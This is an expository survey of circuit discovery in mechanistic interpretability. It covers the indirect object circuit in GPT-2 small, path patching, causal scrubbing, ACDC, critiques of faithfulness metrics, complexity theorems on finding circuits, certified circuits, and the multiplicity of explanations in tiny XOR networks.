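The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences in which one person gives something to another, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects, and compared GPT-2 small's scores for the two names. Across 100,000 sentences, the right name scored 3.56 higher on average, and it had the higher score 99.3 per cent of the time.

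One can solve this task by listing the names, discarding any that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the network's 144 attention heads together do something similar.

| Class of head | Number | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and record where it was |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
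| Induction | 4 | Use that copied information to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

To find these heads, the researchers worked backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching. It measures how much one head affects another part of the network, excluding any effect that passes through other heads.

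1. Run the network on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, and record all the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again with the sending head set to its value from the copy. Hold all other heads at their original values, so that the change can travel only through the residual stream and the neurons. Record the value that the receiving part would now have.
3. Run the original sentence once more with the receiving part set to that value and everything after it running normally. Measure the change in the gap between the two names.

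When the receiving part was the output, this procedure picked out the three name movers, in layers 9 and 10. Wang and colleagues then calculated what these heads would write if they attended only to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. To find what directs the name movers towards "Mary", they patched paths into the name movers' queries, the numbers that determine where a head attends, and found the four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8. Further patching led back to the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads.

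The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals: which name appeared twice, and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from other sentences, which makes the test an interchange intervention. Let $p$ be 1 if the position signal is the original and −1 if it points to the other name. Let $t$ be 1 for the original name signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The gap was then roughly

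$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t.$$

Reversing both signals changed the gap from 3.55 to −3.16, so the network preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The researchers' account predicts both this wrong answer and the original right one.

Removing any one layer of neurons except the first did little harm, but removing all the neuron layers after the first made the network unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues left the neurons' role for later work, along with the question of why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

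### Backup heads

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. The gap between the names fell by only 5 per cent. Heads that had contributed little before were now copying the name, and one of the negative name movers was now widening the gap instead of narrowing it. The team classed the eight strongest of the new copying heads as backup name movers. They suspect that the cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so trains it to work with parts missing.

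Backup heads make ablations misleading. Someone who removed the name movers and saw a 5 per cent drop might conclude that they hardly matter, although they do most of the copying in the intact network. Removing only the backups would make them look unimportant too, because the name movers would still be working. An ablation measures a damaged network, which may rely on a mechanism that the intact network doesn't use.

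For this reason, Wang and colleagues tested more than faithfulness. Their faithfulness test ran the circuit alone, with all other heads fixed at their average values over sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit produced 87 per cent of the network's gap. Their completeness test removed the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the full network $M$, and compared the gaps $F$ that remained:

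$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

This difference should be small for every possible $K$, but 26 heads have 67 million subsets, so the researchers could only try a sample. Random sets and whole classes gave small differences. A search that added heads one at a time to make the difference as large as possible reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original gap. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain most of them. In the minimality test, each head had to have an effect after the researchers removed some other set of heads. All of them did, though some effects were as small as 1 per cent of the gap.

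The three tests can favour different circuits. A smaller circuit left out 13 of the full circuit's 26 heads: the backup heads, the negative heads, two of the induction heads and one of the duplicate token heads. It was more faithful, coming within 0.1 of the network's gap while the full circuit missed it by 0.46, but it was also easier to prove incomplete.

### Causal scrubbing

All of these scores depend on what the experimenter puts in place of the removed parts. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 method from the AI safety organisation where Wang and colleagues worked, derives the replacements from the explanation itself. Suppose a network reads three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D reports whether either check succeeded. The third number and part C make no difference. The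 test then works like this:

1. Choose a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each part that the explanation gives a meaning, choose another input at random for which that meaning has the same value. For part A, (8, 0, 4) qualifies because 8 is also above 3.
3. Repeat this for the parts that feed into it, with new random inputs each time.
4. For parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant, take the value from any random input.
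5. Compute the output from this mixture, repeat many times, and compare the average performance with that of the intact network.

Causal scrubbing simultaneously makes all the swaps that should be harmless according to the explanation. If the explanation is right, performance should not change. The swap test in the adding example looked instead for a specific change in the output. Redwood Research acknowledges that some wrong explanations will pass, because causal scrubbing tests only which inputs are interchangeable for each part of the network. Geiger and colleagues later expressed causal scrubbing, path patching and circuit analysis in the common language of causal abstraction.

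Redwood's researchers applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. In their account, two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing brackets. A third checks that the nesting depth never falls below zero, as it would if a bracket closed before it opened. Scrubbing with the broad version of this account preserved 88 to 93 per cent of the model's performance, on a scale where 100 per cent is the intact model's loss and 0 is the loss after shuffling its outputs among the inputs.

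When they added more detailed claims about how the heads make these checks, the figure fell to 72 per cent, which corresponds to a loss of 1.22. Since 26 per cent of the strings are balanced, a model that ignored the brackets and always gave a 26 per cent chance of "balanced" would do better, with a loss of about 0.57. The percentage is high mainly because the model is very confident, so shuffling its answers produces an extremely high loss. Redwood's researchers still thought the detailed explanation was meaningful, but it was clearly missing part of the mechanism, even in a model built for a single simple task.

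### Automating the search

Conmy and colleagues designed an algorithm, ACDC, to replace the long series of manual patching experiments. It treats the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and layers of neurons. Each node adds to the residual stream, so it can directly affect any later node. As a result, even GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections, or edges.

ACDC starts with the full graph $G$ and works backwards from the output, trying to delete each edge in turn. To test an edge, it gives the receiving part the value that the sending part has on an altered prompt, one that does not call for the behaviour. Let $H$ be the graph so far and $H'$ the same graph without the edge. The algorithm deletes the edge for good if

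$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau,$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the predictions of two graphs differ and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher threshold leaves fewer edges.

One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with 18 or a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These edges included all five types of component in the manual circuit. Researchers still have to choose the behaviour and the prompts, and work out what the remaining parts do.

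The results also depend on the settings. On the indirect object task, ACDC found the negative name movers only at very small thresholds, and in one experiment the order in which it tried the edges changed the result. Order is likely to matter when two edges do the same job, because the rule deletes whichever it tries first while the other is still there. The manual circuit is also an unreliable standard for checking the results. Conmy and colleagues point out that the indirect object circuit has 1,041 edges in their graph, and that the people who found it probably included some unnecessary edges and missed some important ones.

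### How much the score depends on the test

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two had tested their circuits in exactly the same way. They then retested the indirect object circuit with small variations in method. Cutting edges rather than whole heads raised the faithfulness score substantially. The score fell when they replaced values with those from another prompt rather than with an average, and when they made the replacements at every word rather than only at those specified in the circuit. The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, with edges cut at specific words, gave a median score well over 100 per cent, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full network did.

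An average near 100 per cent can also hide large errors. A circuit that produces 20 per cent of the gap on one prompt and 180 per cent on another averages 100 per cent, although it is wrong on both. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between individual prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it carries, including the information that the next word should be a name. Setting it to its average over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only the identity of the name. This explains why the algorithm from Conmy and colleagues had done badly on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs. Some edges in the circuits treated as correct carried only word positions, which are the same for every input. Those edges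 matter when their values are replaced with zeros, but not when they are replaced with values from another input. Once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to search for the circuits and to define the correct ones, all three search algorithms they tested recovered the circuits perfectly.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, changed the prompts instead. They added "Mary was happy" to the middle of the sentence, so that both names appear twice and discarding repeated names leaves no name to choose. In another version, "Mary" appears three times.

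| Prompt | Gap in the full network | Gap in the circuit alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit does much better here than the procedure it is supposed to carry out, and better than the full network. Nainani and colleagues traced this to running the circuit alone, which cuts every path into the duplicate token heads except the one from the second "John". The circuit therefore suppresses only the wrong answer, and it gets the right one because the experimenters removed the other paths. This flaw could not be seen on the original prompts, where "John" was the only repeated name.

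When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the heads and most of the edges of the original circuit, plus extra edges from the added words. The original study had identified the right heads for a wider range of sentences than it tested, but its three-step description of what they do was too simple.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) proposes three statistical tests for an ideal circuit. The circuit and the full network should be equally likely to outperform each other. When the circuit is removed, the performance of the rest of the network should be unrelated to that of the full network. The circuit should also contain no unnecessary edges. Two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three tests. The circuits for indirect objects and later years, both in GPT-2 small, failed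 all three. Of two circuits from smaller transformers, one that continues repeated text passed two tests, and one that completes code documentation passed one.

These standards are strict, and a circuit that fails them can still be useful. Both GPT-2 circuits matched the network's behaviour significantly better than random circuits, even those with 90 per cent of the network's edges. But Shi and colleagues could delete about 20 per cent of the edges in the indirect object circuit, and about half of those in the other circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' minimality result, because Wang and colleagues tested heads rather than edges and chose which other heads to remove before testing each one.

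### Faster searches

By 2026 the search took much less computation. ACDC needs a separate experiment for every edge, whereas newer methods such as edge attribution patching estimate the effects of all the edges together, using gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that another approach, which learns an adjustable gate for each edge, has been applied to CodeLlama-13B, about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small. All these methods are approximate, because finding the best circuit exactly is thought to be intractable.

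Yin and colleagues' own method, CircuitLasso, searches for a circuit without intervening on the network. It records the network's activations on a set of prompts, then fits a linear formula that predicts each part's activations from those of earlier parts, with a penalty that pushes most of the coefficients to zero. The nonzero coefficients become the circuit's edges. They tested it on 16 small transformers with known circuits and on the indirect object task, counting how many edges each proposed circuit had wrong.

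| Method | Average errors per circuit | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |
| The same, with a more careful use of gradients | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |

The gain in speed matters most for the features of sparse autoencoders, which are too numerous for most intervention-based searches. But a regression finds parts that vary together, which need not mean that one affects the other. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a later feature for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and think it probably reflects words that often occur together in the training text. They warn against reading the coefficients as exact causal effects. Anyone building a causal model would therefore still have to test the method's candidate edges by intervention.

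Language models can also do some of the work, but the indirect object circuit is no longer a good test of whether they can discover circuits, because an AI agent that produces the right one may be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 lists the circuit's classes and individual head numbers, citing published work that it wrongly credits to Anthropic.

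### Why the circuits do not add up

Even a perfect circuit of this kind would cover very little. Wang and colleagues' sentences came from 15 templates, and their score compares only two words. On average, the network gives the right name a probability of 49 per cent, so about half of its prediction falls on words that the score leaves out. The averages used in the ablations also supply whatever the sentences have in common, such as that a name should come next, so the circuit need not include the parts of the network that compute this.

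It is also unclear how many circuits a full account would need. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied addition in Gemma 2 2B, whose graph has more than 79,000 edges. He divided the problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, from one to eight. For each group he ranked all the edges by how much removing each one affected the answer, then compared the rankings. The groups fell into roughly five families, depending for instance on whether the first or the second number was longer. Swapping the lengths of the two numbers sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

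No two of the 64 rankings were identical, but small measurement errors would be enough to reorder some of the 79,000 edges. The five families are better evidence that "addition" may not be a single behaviour inside this model, even though the person choosing the prompts sees it as a single task. All the rankings still had something in common, so the families are not separate mechanisms that a researcher could explain independently.

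Shared parts are a problem in GPT-2 small too. Induction heads were first identified by their ability to continue a repeated pattern. If "Dursley" appeared earlier, they help to complete "Durs" with "ley". In the indirect object circuit, they instead pass on information about where a name occurred before. Separate circuit diagrams for these two jobs don't show what an induction head does when a sentence calls for both, so a model of the whole network would need a further rule that covers both jobs and predicts the head's behaviour in such cases.

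The tests do not provide one either, because they run each circuit with the rest of the network held at averages or at values from other prompts. In ordinary text, many behaviours are active together, and what one circuit writes to the residual stream can change what another reads. High scores for the separate circuits therefore don't show that the circuits would predict the network correctly together. The automated searches don't solve this problem either, since ACDC and CircuitLasso return one graph for each task and have no way to merge the graphs. Pooling their edges would restore more and more of the original 32,000 edges without showing how the behaviours interact.

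## How hard it is to compute a circuit: the complexity theorems

The graph that Conmy and colleagues drew of GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, and any subset of them could in principle be the circuit for some behaviour. There are 2<sup>32,000</sup> subsets, or about 10<sup>9,633</sup>. Attention heads are much coarser parts, and the network has only 144. Even so, removing every possible pair of heads takes 10,296 experiments, and removing every possible set of three takes 487,344. The indirect object circuit contains 26 heads, and there are about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> ways to choose 26 heads from 144. A researcher would also have to repeat each experiment on many sentences.

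### Why single tests are not enough

Removing the heads one at a time would take only 144 experiments. That would be enough if every head contributed separately to the output, but the backup name movers show that heads can stand in for one another. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts such interactions into three kinds. At an AND gate, a part works only if all the earlier parts that feed it work. At an OR gate, any one of them is enough, and at an adder, each contributes a share.

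Researchers looked for AND gates, OR gates and adders in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, then removed one or two edges leading into the same part of the model. At AND gates, removing one edge changed the output about as much as removing two. At adders, removing two edges changed it much more than removing one. At OR gates, removing a single edge had little effect, so someone who tested each edge separately would conclude that none of them mattered.

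Chen and colleagues address this by searching in two directions. Noising starts from a normal run and corrupts one value at a time, while denoising starts from a run on an altered prompt and restores one value at a time. Restoring either input to an OR gate switches it on, so denoising finds the OR gates that noising misses. Noising, in turn, finds the AND gates that denoising misses. Using both adds little computation.

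Both searches miss some interactions. If a part needs any two of its three inputs, noising one leaves two working and restoring one supplies only one, so neither test shows a change. Only a test on pairs would reveal the dependence. Noising the inputs of a ten-input OR gate has no effect until all ten are noised. A researcher who doesn't know in advance how the parts interact cannot say how many have to be changed together.

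### What "hard" means

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) is the first systematic study of how much computation such searches need. In the paper's *Appendix* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham warn against judging difficulty by the number of candidates alone. Suppose we want the cheapest set of roads that connects 100 towns, and a road could join any two of them. There are 10<sup>196</sup> ways to connect the towns without a loop, but we can find the cheapest by repeatedly adding the cheapest remaining road that does not close a loop. The structure of the problem makes it unnecessary to try every candidate. To show that finding circuits is hard, we have to show that no such shortcut exists.

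Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Trying every subset of $n$ parts takes $2^n$ steps, which doubles with each extra part. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a fast check can confirm a proposed solution, even if nobody knows a fast way to find one. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast algorithm for one NP-hard problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most experts believe no such algorithm exists, but this is a conjecture (P ≠ NP), and the hardness results below depend on it or on similar conjectures. An NP-complete problem is NP-hard and is also in NP.

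A class called $\Sigma_2^p$ (pronounced "sigma two p") contains problems that are probably harder still. They ask whether there is a choice that works against every possible challenge. For circuits, the question is whether there is a circuit $C$ that agrees with the network $M$ on every input $x$:

$$\exists\, C \subseteq M \ \ \forall x:\ C(x) = M(x).$$

Here even checking a proposed answer is hard in general, because one disagreement among an enormous number of inputs would refute it.

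There are two possible ways around this difficulty. The first is that the problem may be fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that the explosive growth depends only on some quantity $k$ that stays small in practice. For an input of size $n$, the number of steps is then $f(k)\cdot n^c$, where $f$ may grow very fast but the power $c$ is fixed. If $k$ is the number of neurons in the circuit, finding a circuit of 10 neurons might be practical in a network of any size. The second is to accept an answer that is nearly right, such as a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one.

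### The theorems on circuits

Adolfi and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons, which consist only of layers of neurons, like the neuron blocks in a transformer. Their networks output 0 or 1, and a circuit is a subset of the neurons. They distinguish circuits that must work on given inputs from those that must work on every possible input.

| Question about the network | Given inputs | Every input |
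|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit: do some $u$ or fewer neurons give the network's output on their own? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Minimal sufficient circuit: is there one of at most $u$ neurons that contains no smaller sufficient circuit? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Ablation: does removing some $u$ or fewer neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching: can some $k$ or fewer neurons, set to their values on another input, produce that input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
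| Necessary circuit: is there a set of at most $k$ neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Quasi-minimal circuit: find a sufficient circuit and one neuron that it cannot do without | Tractable | Open |

The search for a sufficient circuit stays intractable even if the network has few layers, few inputs and outputs and small weights, and the circuit is shallow, narrow and small, all at the same time. One can always look for a circuit of $k$ neurons by trying every group of that size, but in a network of $n$ neurons the number of groups grows roughly as $n^k$. The theorem rules out an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in $n$ with an exponent that does not depend on $k$. Ablation and patching also stay hard when the network is shallow and the set of neurons is small. Bounding both the depth and the width of the whole network makes the search for a sufficient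 circuit tractable, but only because the network then has so few neurons that one can try every subset.

These problems are also hard to approximate. Adolfi and colleagues rule out fast algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest sufficient circuit, and fast algorithms that can get within any chosen percentage of its size, given more computing time. They also rule out several kinds of algorithm that are allowed to fail occasionally. Their proof for sufficient circuits does not rule out a fast algorithm that always stays within, say, twice the smallest size. For necessary circuits, they rule out such an algorithm for any fixed multiple.

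A causal model has to be short enough to read, but it does not have to be the shortest possible, and one twice as long could be just as useful. The theorems are therefore a stronger objection to claims of having found *the* minimal circuit than to the search for a readable one.

### Where the hardness comes from

The proof for sufficient circuits turns a well-known NP-hard problem into a neural network. The problem is to decide, given a group of people and a list of who is friends with whom, whether the group contains $k$ people who are all friends with one another. Such a set is called a clique.

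The network has four layers:

1. One input neuron, which is on.
2. One neuron for each person. The input neuron switches all of them on.
3. One neuron for each friendship. It comes on only if the neurons for both friends are on.
4. One output neuron. It gives 1 if at least $k(k-1)/2$ friendship neurons are on, which is the number of pairs among $k$ people.

Suppose four people, A, B, C and D, have the friendships AB, BC, CD, DA and AC. The network then has 11 neurons. For $k = 3$, the output neuron needs three friendships, and the full network supplies five, so the output is 1. A circuit of eight neurons can give the same output. The input neuron, the output neuron and three friendships take up five places, which leaves room for three people. Keeping AB, BC and AC works because these friendships involve only A, B and C. Keeping AB, BC and CD would not work because they involve four people,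 so the circuit would need a ninth neuron.

In general, a circuit of at most $k(k-1)/2 + k + 2$ neurons has to fit $k(k-1)/2$ friendships among $k$ people, which is possible only if every pair of them are friends. A fast way to find small circuits would therefore be a fast way to find cliques. Each neuron is simple, and the difficulty lies in choosing neurons that work together. The network in this argument has only four layers and all its connections have a weight of 1, so limiting depth and weights doesn't remove the difficulty.

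This network has only one input neuron, so it cannot show how much harder it is to find a circuit that works for every input. To show this, Adolfi and colleagues built a network from a logical formula that is true whatever values its variables take. Finding a small circuit in that network means finding a few terms of the formula that are enough to keep it true for all those values.

A search can find a circuit that works on the prompts a researcher tried without addressing the harder question of whether it works on all inputs. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why some circuits look faithful on one set of data and fail on another, as the indirect object circuit did when Nainani and colleagues repeated a name.

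### An earlier result about inputs

Researchers had already found a similar pattern in explanations of which inputs matter. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) tested the common belief that simple models are more interpretable than neural networks. They compared multilayer perceptrons with perceptrons, which just add up weighted inputs, and with a generalised form of decision tree. One problem they studied was finding the fewest input values that must change to alter the decision, which is tractable for both simple models but NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons.

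Another question was whether a small set of input values is enough to fix the decision, whatever the other values are. In a loan decision, income and debt might settle the outcome regardless of age and address. Finding such a set of at most a given size is tractable for perceptrons, NP-complete for the tree models and $\Sigma_2^p$-complete for multilayer perceptrons. Which of the two simple models is easier to analyse depends on the question, however. Counting how many ways of filling in missing values lead to a "yes" is tractable for the tree models but as hard for perceptrons as for multilayer perceptrons.

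Barceló and colleagues also found questions that are harder to answer for deep networks than for shallow ones. Adolfi and colleagues later proved that finding a small set of decisive input values is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer. Both results concern explanations in terms of the input. The later theorems on circuits extend the same kind of analysis to the neurons inside the network.

### What can be found quickly

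The quasi-minimal circuit in the last row of the table is a much weaker kind of explanation, but a simple binary search finds it. The full network gives the right output and the empty one does not, so if we remove the neurons one after another, in any order, the removal of some neuron must break the output. To find that neuron, we test the network at the halfway point, keep the half of the sequence in which the break must lie, and repeat. For 1,000 neurons this takes about ten tests.

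The result is a circuit that works on the given input and one neuron that this circuit needs. The circuit may also contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that pruning algorithms such as ACDC do well because they are suited to finding circuits of this kind, and that this also explains why the circuits often contain unnecessary parts. These parts may not matter to a researcher who wants to switch a behaviour off, but they are a defect in a causal model, because the reader would look for a role that they do not have.

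It is also practical to check whether a network keeps its output after the removal of any $k$ neurons from a chosen set, as long as the set is small. The problem is intractable in general, but a set of 10 neurons has only 1,024 subsets to try, however large the rest of the network is. Researchers could therefore search thoroughly for backup mechanisms among a few suspected parts, but not among all 144 heads.

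### Do the theorems apply to trained networks?

These are worst-case results, so finding circuits in trained networks may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues did not train the clique network. They chose its weights so that finding a small circuit would mean solving a hard puzzle, and training may rarely or never produce anything like it. The theorems also describe how the computation required grows across an unlimited family of networks. GPT-2 small is a single network of fixed size, and the theorems don't rule out that its circuits are easy to find.

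Adolfi and colleagues reply that too little is known about the structure of trained networks to assume that it makes circuits easier to find. Worst-case analysis shows what an algorithm can guarantee without that assumption. They accept that the structure might help, but think the evidence so far is against this, because existing search methods often give conflicting results or circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. They also point out that transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, so the theorems are relevant to searches for circuits of neurons in language models.

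Experiments are not very convincing evidence that computing circuits is hard. Crude search methods would produce untidy circuits even if the problem were easy, and studies often disagree because they use different tests, as Miller and colleagues showed. The problems remain hard for algorithms that are allowed to fail in a small number of cases, but that does not settle whether they are hard for trained networks. Trained networks are a minute fraction of all possible networks, so an algorithm could work on nearly all trained networks and still fail on most networks.

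NP-completeness also does not rule out solving a problem in practice. One can translate any NP-complete problem into satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Programs for solving satisfiability often do well on large practical examples, and Adolfi and colleagues propose using them for circuits that have to work on given inputs. They do not expect the same translation to work for circuits that have to cover every input.

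Known structure can greatly affect how hard these problems are. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies when an input to a system can be removed without changing any of the system's decisions. If the system is a compact program that one can run but whose structure gives no help, deciding whether even a single input is unnecessary is coNP-complete. (A "no" answer to a coNP problem can be confirmed quickly, here by giving two cases that differ only in that input and lead to different decisions.) If the system accepts only some combinations of inputs, choosing a sufficient set within a budget can be $\Sigma_2^p$-complete.

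But Simas could answer the question completely for a small classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier divides an image into 16 blocks, each with one of four values, which gives about 4.3 billion possible images. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce every decision on the 510 distinct held-out images, but 15 are needed for all possible images. Simas proved this without running billions of images, because the classifier is a decision tree. Each final branch covers a simple range of block values and gives one answer, so comparing the branches is enough.

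The example concerns inputs rather than internal parts, but for circuits too, how hard it is to prove that a part is unnecessary depends heavily on whether the model's structure is already visible. A decision tree's structure is visible, but researchers are still trying to find the structure of a trained language model.

### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, found circuits in trained image networks and proved them faithful. Each proof covers a region of inputs, such as every image made by changing each pixel of a given image by up to a small amount $\varepsilon$. Throughout the region, the circuit's score for the correct answer stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full network's score.

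To prove this, they place a copy of the circuit next to the full network and feed both the same input, so that the pair forms one larger network. They then use α,β-CROWN, a program that proves bounds on a neural network's outputs, to show that the two scores never differ by more than $\delta$ anywhere in the region. To find the circuit, they go through the parts one at a time and remove each one if the program can prove that the smaller circuit still meets the guarantee.

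For comparison, they ran the same search with an ordinary test on sample images in place of the proof. Each circuit had to cover three images, and the results are averages over at least 100 such groups. The parts were neurons in the digit network and filters in the others. (A filter looks for one pattern across an image.)

| Network | Parts | Circuit size, ordinary test | Circuit size, proof | Ordinary circuits that met the guarantee | Time, ordinary test | Time, proof |
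|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 991 s |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 2,971 s |

For every network, more than half of the ordinary circuits failed on some input close to the images used to find them. Adding between one and three parts on average fixed this. But the proof made the search thousands of times slower and took about 50 minutes for a network with 72 filters.

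Hadad and colleagues also dealt with the arbitrary choice of what to put in place of the removed parts. They required the circuit to work for every value those parts take on any input in a region, instead of using zeros or averages. Between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits found with zeros or averages met this requirement. The certified circuits were about the same size as the others, and slightly smaller for the digit network.

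The proofs show that a circuit is faithful in the region, but not that it is the smallest. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality and illustrate them with a toy network whose inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1. Part $v_1$ copies $x_2$, while $v_2$ and $v_3$ both copy $x_1$. Parts $v_4$ and $v_5$ both compute $x_1 \oplus x_2$, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1, and $v_6$ is always 0. The output combines all six parts with $\oplus$, so equal parts cancel and the network returns $x_2$.

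| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example in the toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | $v_1$ |

Removing any one part from the circuit of $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ gives wrong answers, but removing both $v_2$ and $v_3$ leaves a circuit that works, because those two cancel each other. A search that tests one part at a time can get stuck at the three-part circuit because adding a part to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful.

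If adding parts to a circuit never breaks its guarantee, a single pass through the parts always finds a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that their combined guarantee on inputs and replacement values has this property under certain conditions, one of which is that any values the parts can take separately can also occur together. This condition is very hard to meet in a layered network, because each layer computes its values from those of the layer before, so values taken from two different inputs usually can't occur together.

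Hadad and colleagues also give a method for finding the smallest faithful circuit when the same property holds. It looks for groups of parts whose removal breaks the network. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each such group, so the smallest set of parts that meets this condition is the smallest faithful circuit. If the method has found only some of the groups, the smallest set for those groups gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. They tried this on 50 images of digits, with groups of up to three neurons. In some cases the circuit from the simpler search was already as small as the lower limit, which proved that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

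For 31 neurons there are at most 4,991 such groups. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small there would be 497,784, and for each one the program would have to prove or refute a property of a far larger network. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification programs cannot handle state-of-the-art models. Proving properties of a network is NP-hard in general, and some queries timed out even on these small networks.

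Certified circuits also grow as the region they must cover gets larger. In the digit network, the average circuit had about 16 of the 31 neurons when each input value could change by up to 0.01. When the limit was 0.05, it had almost 29, and the search took 28 minutes instead of 10. A circuit of that size is hardly simpler than the network, although it still covers only inputs close to three images.

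## Many explanations for one network: exhaustive enumeration in tiny models

In Hadad and colleagues' toy network, one faithful circuit copies $x_2$ and another reaches the same answer through $x_1 \oplus x_2$. Both give the right answer on every input, so proving that a circuit is faithful doesn't establish which of them describes the network.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied how common such rivals are in trained networks. They used networks small enough to list the candidate explanations and count how many passed the usual tests.

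### Counting explanations of XOR

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, written $\oplus$ above, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation had to consist of logic gates, such as AND and OR, and the neurons that carry them out. Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways, which correspond to two styles of research.

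- **Circuit first.** They ran every possible sub-network on its own and kept those that got every answer right. Within each one, they went through the neurons layer by layer and listed every logic gate that matched the neuron's activity. Wang and colleagues had worked in roughly this order on the indirect object circuit.
- **Algorithm first.** They started from a logical formula for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They kept a placement only if every interchange intervention gave the output that the formula predicts.

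| Network | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| Main XOR example | 85 circuits with 45,543 interpretations | 2 formulas tried, both fit, in 159 placements |
| Another XOR network | 59 circuits with 114,230 interpretations | 56 formulas tried, 4 fit, in 12 placements |
| Median for single gates, 2 neurons per hidden layer | 38 interpretations | 8 placements |
| Median for single gates, 5 neurons per hidden layer | 910,000 interpretations | 3,700 placements |

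Most people would call the two formulas in the main example different algorithms. One computes "A or B" and "not both", then combines them with AND. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then combines them with OR. The network behaved as though it implemented each of them.

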